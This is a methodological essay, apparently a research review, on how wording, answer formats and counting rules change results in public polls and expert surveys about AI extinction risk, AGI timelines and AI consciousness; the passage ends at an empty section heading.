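Advocacy groups commission many of the polls on AI policy, and they choose the questions. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question asks only whether such misuse could happen, so it is hard to see how anyone could confidently answer no. Some of the 37% who did not say yes may have been judging how likely such misuse is, and others may not have read the question closely.

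In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The question mentioned no drawback, and few people would turn down a safety device without one. Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, also found 86% support for independent safety standards, even though it told respondents that the standards might slow AI development. An advocate's result is more credible when a neutral pollster finds similar support despite a stated drawback, though the two policies here are different.

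Advocates report levels of support for an AI pause that are at the upper end of poll results but not far above the rest. Common Dreams describes a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which over two-thirds agreed with a bill to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and to ban superintelligence. That is close to the 69% that YouGov found with its open-letter wording in 2023. Neither result separates the effect of a sponsor's wording from the effect of the policy described, since a pause that lasts until guardrails exist is a different proposal from a six-month one. Only a split-sample experiment, which randomly gives half the respondents the advocate's wording and half a neutral one, would separate the two effects.

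Agree/disagree questions need statements on both sides, as in AIMS, and a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) had them. In that survey, 49.5% of respondents disagreed with a strong statement against AI, that creating it would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 35.6% agreed with a strong statement for it, that not creating it would be irresponsible given those benefits. These positions don't conflict, since someone may think creating AI is permissible but not required. But a headline based on the first question would make the public sound friendlier to AI than one based on the second.

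### Lists, open questions and the name of the danger

The questions so far all mention AI, while an open question leaves respondents to bring it up themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and 9% named AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of such dangers, had already used the same open format with smaller samples.

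A few months later, YouGov put its standard question to 1,110 US adults. MarketingProfs reports that 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race, four times the 9% who had named it in Britain. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two countries, but most of it probably arises because people accept a danger that a pollster mentions more readily than they think of it themselves. Neither figure is wrong, though each has limits. The 9% leaves out anyone who takes AI seriously but thinks of three worse dangers first, so it isn't the share who believe AI might cause extinction. The 36% may include people who had never considered the idea before they read the question.

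Rethink Priorities' 2023 US survey shows how much results can vary depending on the question, even among the same respondents. About 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, fewer than chose any of the other four threats listed. But 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. When asked how much they worried about AI, 72% said little or not at all. Responses to YouGov's question about concern that same spring suggested that the public was almost evenly divided.

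People can report more concern about extinction when a poll names a specific cause. In April 2023, YouGov first asked respondents about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI and 66% about extinction by nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction in general. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more probable than the general event that contains it.

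The word "technology" may have the same effect. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens whether they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were. AI is a technology, so this share should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI alone. But when YouGov asked about AI that year, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. The overall share was probably above 41%, because if liberals, moderates and conservatives were equally numerous, fewer than 18% of moderates would have to be concerned to bring it below that. The polls took place at different times in a year when AI was constantly in the news, so only an experiment that randomly assigned the two words could show how much of the difference is due to wording.

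### Whether longer scales help

A longer scale can reduce noise and separate different fears. In October 2025 Travis M., writing for the research site Clearer Thinking, asked people in the US how worried they were about 16 separate AI concerns. With a design like this, researchers can distinguish people who fear mass unemployment from people who fear extinction. On a single question about the risks of AI, both get the same score, though the difference matters for policy. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

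The benefit of asking several questions about the same fear depends on what the researcher wants to know. One question can be enough to estimate a national average, because random noise in individual answers mostly cancels out across respondents. A question with a reliability of 0.5 doubles the variance of the answers, so a sample of 2,000 gives an average about as precise as 1,000 noise-free answers would. A researcher who wants to know which people are worried, and whether their worry predicts how they vote, needs several questions because averaging across respondents doesn't remove the noise from each person's answer.

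Adding up ratings of different AI concerns can hide how little someone fears extinction. A person who gives the lowest rating to extinction and the highest to 15 other concerns, such as fraud and lost jobs, would still score 94% of the maximum. Large differences between concerns are common. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 84% were concerned about the effect of technology on misinformation, while 41% were concerned that it would end the human race. A total score for perceived AI threat would mostly reflect the everyday worries that nearly everyone shares.

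A longer scale doesn't remove a wording effect that all its questions share. If every item starts by asking how worried people are, and that phrase makes them sound more worried than they feel, the average of 16 items is as inflated as any one of them. So although scales are better than single questions for comparing individuals and distinguishing between fears, they don't give a more trustworthy estimate of how many Americans are afraid.

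### What survives a change of wording

The direction of opinion on policy is the result least affected by wording. More people chose the cautious side than the other whether pollsters offered two options or four, asked about pace or regulation, or mentioned costs. The smallest lead in the pause polls was 17 points, in Politico's (48% to 31%). On the risk itself, however, the side with more people changes with the question. A majority in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk, but most voters in Jain's poll did not call extinction likely.

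AI's rank among possible causes of extinction was also fairly stable, at least before 2026. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, it ranked fifth of nine for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. On YouGov's August 2025 list, a pandemic came third at 26%, behind nuclear war and climate change. The September 2026 polls didn't include other threats, so they can't show whether AI has moved up.

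Changing the surrounding questions does not always change the level of concern people report. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov moved the pause question to after the one about AI and extinction, added eight other threats, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were concerned was 46%, the same as in the first poll. This is good evidence for the figure, but only for this question. Pollsters who used other wording in 2026 got figures from 27% to 73%.

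A pollster can still track trends by keeping the question the same and asking it often enough. On YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov 2023; 1,989 adults) and to 36% at the end of 2024, then rose between March and June 2025. The 7-point fall between November 2023 and the end of 2024 is well beyond the two polls' combined margin of error of about 3.6 points. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 would show concern rising among liberals and flat among conservatives, but would miss the national fall in between.

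Comparisons between groups are less dependable than trends, as party differences show most clearly. In late spring 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC the same. President Trump had come out against slowing AI down in the meantime, so the gap may have widened, but results from two different pollsters can't prove it. Politico found a gap of only 10 points between Harris and Trump voters on the risk to humanity, while YouGov found a gap of 24 points between Democrats and Republicans on whether the risks are very serious.

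The effect of age is even less clear. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity, and AP-NORC also found more concern among the young. But in YouGov's poll of late spring 2026, 28% of adults under 45 said AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. A young person can, without contradiction, fear a catastrophe and still want the technology. Polls have more consistently found greater concern among people who are familiar with AI. In 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall.

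## Whether estimates of extinction risk survive a change of format

Most polls of the public ask how worried people are or how serious a risk is, while surveys of experts usually ask for a probability. The number people give can depend heavily on the format in which they give it, even though 5% ought to mean the same to everyone. The most striking evidence comes from a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

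### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

In the tournament, experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats estimated the chances of various catastrophes. So did "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose medians were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

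The institute then went back to the graduates with ten examples of events with known probabilities. They included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates stated each risk as "1 in X" by filling in X. Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. Since 5% is 1 in 20 and 2% is 1 in 50, the estimates had shrunk by these factors:

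any cause: 15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

AI: 30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000

With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance to about 530. A government could justify enormous spending on prevention if it believed the first estimate, but very little if it believed the second.

The question's examples and answer format changed at the same time, so it is unclear which one affected people's answers. The graduates may have learned from the examples how small a probability can be, or they may have just copied a number. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further test in *#200*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). When his team removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They apparently meant "as unlikely as anything here" rather than a particular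 probability.

The format itself could also have affected the estimates. A commenter on the announcement argued that 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal. A person who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might then write very different numbers in the two formats. A test proposed in another comment would have some people answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning, and others answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. Only the first group should give tiny estimates if the examples cause the drop, and only the second if the format does.

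Another weakness of the follow-up is that the same people answered twice, with no comparison group that answered twice without the examples. When a question is repeated after a lesson on rare events, respondents may take it as a hint that their first answer was too high.

The lower estimate is not necessarily the more accurate one. Karger demonstrated the method on his interviewer by asking for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger also described early results from an experiment with a few hundred people, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate forecasts than others. Researchers can check such forecasts against death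 records, but to apply the most accurate format to extinction by AI, they have to assume that it also works for events that have never happened.

The graduates' relative estimates changed much less than their absolute ones. Their median estimate for AI was 40% of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. People may be fairly consistent about which dangers are larger even if they have no steady idea of how large each one is.

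### Whether experts would move as far

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, his institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts had views on the subject before the tournament and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If the experts' estimates for AI fell by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000, so the eightfold disagreement between the groups would almost disappear.

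Experts do hold on to their estimates when other people argue with them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's estimates. But both groups answered in the same format throughout, so this result doesn't show how they would respond to a list of rare events.

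An experiment on experts wouldn't need many of them. Suppose their answers have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, which is a very wide spread. With 100 people per format, the margin of error on the difference between the average logarithms would be

1.96 × √(2 × 2² / 100) ≈ 0.55

or slightly more than half an order of magnitude. Such an experiment could detect a fourfold change, and the graduates' estimates changed by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

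### What the ESPAI variants test

ESPAI is large enough for that experiment and already assigns question variants at random. But its variants change the wording of the risk questions, and all of them ask for percentages. Everyone first divides 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, machines that outperform people at every task. Respondents then get one version of a more direct question. The basic version asks how likely AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asks how likely human inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome. A version introduced in 2023 adds a 100-year limit to the basic question. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts.

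| Question | Respondents, 2022 | Respondents, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances, no time limit | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 162 | 661 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 655 | not asked | 5% | 41% |

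The median estimate for loss of control is 10%, twice the 5% median for AI advances in general, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. The medians exaggerate the gap because people answer in round numbers. For loss of control, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, which put the median at 10%. For AI advances in general, 47% did, which left the median at 5%. The difference between those shares is four points, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points.

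For the same reason, the median can stay the same even when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, as it had been in 2016. The median also differs between surveys of AI researchers. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of 2% for the same outcome among 524 people who had published at two of the leading conferences.

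Respondents seem to give lower estimates when the question sets a time limit, as they logically should. With a 100-year limit, 41% put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% without it. The gap is slightly larger than chance would readily explain.

The lowest share, 38%, comes from the question that made people divide 100% among five outcomes. Logically, it should be the highest, because the question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. A likely explanation is that people assign less probability to the worst outcome when they must also assign some to four others, whereas people asked about a single disaster focus only on it. Some respondents may also have counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". Either way, the effect is modest, at most nine points for the versions without a time limit that ask about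 AI advances or HLMI.

AI researchers' estimates hold up well when the wording changes. These variants can't settle the separate doubt raised by the XPT follow-up, because nobody in ESPAI answered in odds or saw a list of rare events. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### Whether 5% means 5%

Katja Grace doubts the suggestion that researchers write 5% when they mean something like 0.0001%. According to AI Impacts, she thinks that someone with so low an estimate who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

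The XPT graduates are a counterexample. Their median for extinction was also 5%, but the same group later gave 1 in 15 million. They may have changed their minds between the two surveys, or followed the examples without believing the result. But their first answers can't have been firm estimates that ruled out tiny probabilities. Karger paraphrases an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. People may use a percentage to express a mood, as they might use the word "unlikely".

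Grace also points to the rest of the distribution. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them had meant a minuscule number. This argument is stronger, but it supports some ESPAI results better than others. In the question on the outcomes of HLMI, 58% of researchers gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If just over one in seven of them really meant less, the median would drop below 5%. The 38% who gave it at least 10% are harder to explain away. Even if half of them meant something tiny, 19% of the researchers would still see a risk of at least 10%.

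Her last argument is that if seeing other examples of rare events makes people lower their estimates, those who have thought a lot about AI's social impacts should have lowered theirs already. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher estimates. But people who find the risk alarming are also more likely to keep thinking about it, which could hide a drop in estimates caused by reflection. Researchers who had given the topic little or no thought also had a median estimate of 5%. That agreement may mean that the estimate is robust, or that 5% is what people write when they consider something unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

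Grace adds that, as far as she knows, the XPT effect has appeared only once, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more accurate. Both are fair reasons against replacing 5% with 1 in 15 million, but they don't show that the estimate would stay at 5% if the format changed in the same way. For now, ESPAI is good evidence that many AI researchers don't rule out a catastrophe, but weak evidence that the typical researcher's estimate is 5% rather than, say, 0.5%.

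### What "extinction or disempowerment" hides

In January 2024, according to Scientific American, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Two of the three direct questions did have a median of 5%, but they covered disempowerment as well as extinction. If E is the event that everyone dies and D is the event that people survive but permanently lose power over their future, then

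P(E or D) = P(E) + P(D)

An answer of 5% could be 4.5% for extinction and 0.5% for disempowerment, or the reverse. Grace's team chose the combined wording to capture every outcome that would effectively end humanity. She acknowledges that simplifying the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, and that the two words may bring different causes to mind. For example, "extinction" may suggest an engineered virus, and "disempowerment" a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. In written comments, some respondents named dangers other than extinction. Asking for the two probabilities separately would show how much of the total is literal extinction.

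In the XPT, the gap between experts and superforecasters depended on which outcome they were forecasting. Besides extinction, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2100 and the median superforecaster 9%. The median expert estimate was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times theirs for extinction. Reporting only the extinction estimates makes the two groups seem further apart than reporting only the catastrophe estimates.

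In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either very concerned or sceptical about AI. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Both the period and the definition had changed, so either could account for most of the narrowing. Anyone who saw only the 2100 estimates would wrongly conclude that the sceptics thought AI was safe.

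Other surveys of AI researchers leave out both extinction and probabilities. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. A respondent could agree while thinking the chance was 1% or 50%. The 36% therefore measures something different from ESPAI's 38%, which is the share of respondents who gave a catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance.

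### The same forecast in two directions

The best test of how question format affects AI researchers' answers concerns when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. In the 2023 ESPAI, the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 17 years away for the half of respondents randomly assigned to name years, and 34 years away for the half assigned to name probabilities. The team calculated both dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

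The gap appears in the raw answers, so it doesn't come from the curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that respondents asked for a date gave a median of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. Respondents asked for a probability gave a median of 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. At both the 10% and the 50% level, HLMI was half as many years away when respondents were asked for a date.

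The effect also appears for narrower milestones. When respondents were asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do all the work of a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When others were asked in what year the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys all produced later dates when respondents were given years rather than probabilities, so random variation can't explain the pattern.

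The answers may differ because asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely assumes that such a year exists, whereas someone asked about a particular year can enter 0%. A few respondents coped with the date format by naming absurdly distant years, which gave a mean of about 457,000 years for a 90% chance, compared with a median of 50. Respondents may also take a list of 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint that these are reasonable periods to consider, and spread their probabilities across them.

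Changing the question format shifted the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the overall forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues could still detect the move because they used both formats in both surveys. A researcher who compared a survey that fixed probabilities with a later one that fixed years could have missed it, or reported that respondents now expected AI later.

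If the question format changes estimates of when HLMI will arrive, it also changes the risk implied for a given period. Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI, if it arrives, carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one format leads them to give a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and another leads them to give 30%, the implied risk from HLMI arriving in that period is 5% under the first and 3% under the second. The same choice of format arises in surveys about AI minds. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave respondents either fixed dates or fixed probabilities.

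Questions about tasks and questions about occupations produce very different dates for full automation, and Adamczewski prefers reporting a range to averaging the two formats into a single date. Combining both sets of answers, he concludes that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He found that fitting more flexible curves barely changed the overall result, but using the median of people's forecasts instead of the mean changed it considerably, so a published forecast can depend on analysts' choices as well as the survey answers.

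### When a share of votes became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure came from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The experts' average answer for slow progress was 28%.

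In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first objected that the published summary left out the words "best matching", because the real world might move more slowly than the slow scenario and still match it best. A co-author of the report accepted this and promised to add the qualification. Bouchard then raised the deeper problem that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress will answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that result.

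The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two quantities can be. The following example uses similar numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose it if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities:

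0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

Her answer is 12 points higher than her belief. If a forecaster with the same view of the panel answers 23%, her probability of rapid progress is only about (23 − 20) / (85 − 20), or 5%. The published 23% would equal the experts' own probability only if they expected the panel to be unanimous and right. Under a score based on absolute error, the forecaster's best answer would be 20%, because she should then predict the more likely of the two results.

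Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. Some people may have given their own probability of rapid progress, which is what the institute first reported. Nobody can now tell how many did, so correcting the text can't reveal what the experts believed.

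The institute used the complicated wording so that it could score and reward forecasts. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the panel's vote will be a fact. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood but considered the question one of the most important in it. He suggested asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding a scoreable question about the panel. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement.

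Bouchard had a third objection, which the correction didn't address. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, as well as household robots that could load a dishwasher. Because no scenario described near stagnation, respondents may have taken considerable progress for granted. The report's author replied that some panelists held the opposite view, that the slow scenario had already arrived. Software has since come closer to that scenario. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three hours. But even an accurate scenario could have influenced the answers, and only a second version of the question with a slower option could show whether it did. The author said that LEAP would include experiments on framing.

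In spring 2026 the panel answered a clearer question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a median 80% probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This time the answer is a probability, but it is still a forecast of how the panel will vote.

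The experts' median year for AGI was 2050, but they had to assume that the panel would agree before 2100. Someone who gave both median answers, an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and a 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption, would have a 40% overall chance of agreement by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' medians put 75% at 2065, so a straight line between the two dates gives about 2057, roughly seven years later than a headline that AI experts expect AGI by 2050 would suggest.

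## What single questions about AI consciousness measure

Surveys on AI consciousness disagree about as widely as surveys on AI risk. In the 2023 AIMS survey, about one in five US adults said that some existing AI was sentient. But *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) found that two-thirds of its US sample thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. Each result comes from a single question, and most of the gap between them comes from the answer options and how the researchers counted the responses.

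### From one in five to two-thirds

The AIMS question about existing AIs offered three answers: yes, no and not sure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), another version of the AIMS paper, shows that 42% answered no. About 20% answered yes, which leaves roughly 38% unsure. On the AIMS question about ChatGPT, only about 10% said it was sentient.

Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 US residents. Respondents read a short description of ChatGPT and rated it from 1 (it clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). A third chose 1. The researchers counted everyone who chose 2 or higher as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT.

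Applying the same rule to AIMS would mean counting everyone who didn't answer "no", which gives 58%. That is much closer to Colombatto and Fleming's 67% than to the published one in five. The comparison is imperfect, because people who are "not sure" about any AI might still give ChatGPT a rating of 1. But the two surveys could have found similar opinions, with a minority believing that AI is conscious and a majority not ruling it out.

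The AIMS team could have published a different figure from the same question by leaving out people who were unsure. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a supplement to the 2023 survey, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) reported agree/disagree statements as shares of people who had an opinion, but questions with a "not sure" option as shares of all respondents. Leaving out the unsure would have raised the yes share on sentience from 20% to 32% (20 / (20 + 42)).

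The table shows how far the surveys differ. It includes a later US study, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, and a Polish one, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*

| Survey | Respondents | Question (paraphrase) | Answers offered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | US adults from commercial panels | Are any existing robots/AIs sentient? | Yes, no, not sure | "Yes" | About 20% |
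| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US residents | Does ChatGPT have conscious experiences? | 1 to 100 | Any rating above 1 | 67% |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults | Does ChatGPT have conscious experiences? | 1 to 100 | Any rating above 1 | 57% |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 members of a Polish online panel | How capable is ChatGPT of conscious experience? | 1 to 100 | At least minimal consciousness | 74% |
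| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers | How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | A probability | The median answer | Public 5%, researchers 1% |

Accounts of the US result soon left out the counting rule, under which a rating of 2 out of 100 is enough to put someone in the majority they describe. A University of Waterloo press release, *Is AI conscious?*, answered its title question with "Most people say yes". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* said that most people believe chatbots have such experiences "just like humans". A later academic paper, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, cites the finding as evidence that conversational AI elicits "high attributions of consciousness".

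### What a rating above 1 means

Colombatto and colleagues published enough detail to show that most of the ratings were low. In July and August 2024, they gave the 1-to-100 question to a new US sample. Of the 410 people they kept in the analysis, 57% chose a rating above 1, but the median was 6 and the mean was 21.5. Counting only ratings above 6 would therefore have reduced the share from 57% to no more than 50%.

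The average rating of those who went above 1 was

(21.5 − 0.43 × 1) / 0.57 ≈ 37

So even the people the researchers counted as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT were, on average, closer to denying it than affirming it.

The paper doesn't give the share above the midpoint, but its mean sets a limit. If a share p of respondents chose 51 or more and everyone else chose at least 1, the mean must be at least

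51p + (1 − p) = 1 + 50p

With a mean of 21.5, the share of respondents above the midpoint (p) can't exceed 20.5 / 50, or 41%. It would reach 41% only if all of them had chosen exactly 51 and everyone else exactly 1, so the real share must be lower. The team has put its anonymised data online, so anyone can calculate the exact share. A headline based on that share would probably have said that most Americans doubt ChatGPT is conscious.

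Small slips also matter more when researchers count every answer above the bottom of a long scale as attributing some consciousness. Suppose that half of the public is certain ChatGPT has no experiences, but a fifth of those people stop the slider at 2 or 3 instead of 1. The share who seem to attribute some consciousness rises from 50% to 60%. Careless answers also inflate the share, because someone who picks a number from 1 to 100 at random has a 99% chance of landing above 1, compared with a one in three chance of picking "yes" on a question with three answers.

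The meaning of the numbers between the two ends is also unclear. Colombatto and Fleming describe their respondents in one place as seeing "some possibility" of consciousness and in another as seeing "varying degrees" of it. Live Science explained the scale as a measure of confidence. A person who chooses 30 may think there is a 30% chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious, or may be sure that it is dimly conscious. The first person thinks that worrying about how people treat ChatGPT would probably prove mistaken, while the second already thinks that it has experiences.

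People who don't rule out AI consciousness are worth studying because even a small chance of it could matter morally if AI systems can suffer. A question that offers only "yes," "no" and "not sure" would hide these people among the "no" and "not sure" responses. But it is a mistake to report that they believe AI is conscious. Most people also don't seem to treat a slight possibility as a reason to act. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%.

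### AI researchers and the public on one question

Dreksler's team avoided some of these problems by asking directly for probabilities. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They defined an AI with subjective experience as one that perceives or feels things from its own point of view, for example by seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure or pain. Some respondents then estimated the probability that such an AI would exist by given dates, and others named the years by which that probability would reach given levels.

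| Question | AI researchers, median | US public, median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never happens | 10% | 25% |

The averages for the present were 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, much higher than the medians. A minority in each group must have given high probabilities, so neither the average nor the median alone describes the whole group.

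These answers also show that counting everyone above the bottom of a scale is misleading. The researchers' median was 1%, so at least half of those asked gave a probability of 1% or more. Colombatto and Fleming's rule would count all of them as attributing some possibility of subjective experience to current AI. Few people who saw only that count would guess that the median was so low.

Colombatto and Fleming saw a discrepancy between public intuition and expert opinion when they compared the number of people who chose 2 or more with specialists' view that current language models are very unlikely to be conscious. But someone who thinks consciousness very unlikely can also choose 2. When Dreksler's team asked AI researchers and the public the same question, their median answers for the present differed by only four percentage points. AI researchers aren't specialists in consciousness, however,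 and philosophers and neuroscientists, whom the team recommends surveying next, might differ more from the public.

These forecasts didn't depend much on the question format, unlike the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two formats in the date at which the probability reached 50%. This supports the middle of the forecast more than its later part, because people who had to name years could not answer "never". The team warns that this may have made their dates too early.

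AIMS produced a much shorter forecast. The median US adult in 2023 expected sentient AI in five years, according to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary*. Dreksler's public sample saw a 10% chance of it within six years and a 50% chance within 26 years. AIMS respondents gave a single number of years, and some may have given the earliest date that seemed realistic to them. Leaving out people who answered "never" may also have shortened the AIMS forecast. Pauketat and colleagues report in the supplement that they did this when calculating medians for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. If they did the same for sentient AI, the five-year median describes only people who expect it to arrive at some point. In Dreksler's survey, the typical member of the public saw a one-in-four chance that AI will never have subjective experience.

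### Seeming conscious and being conscious

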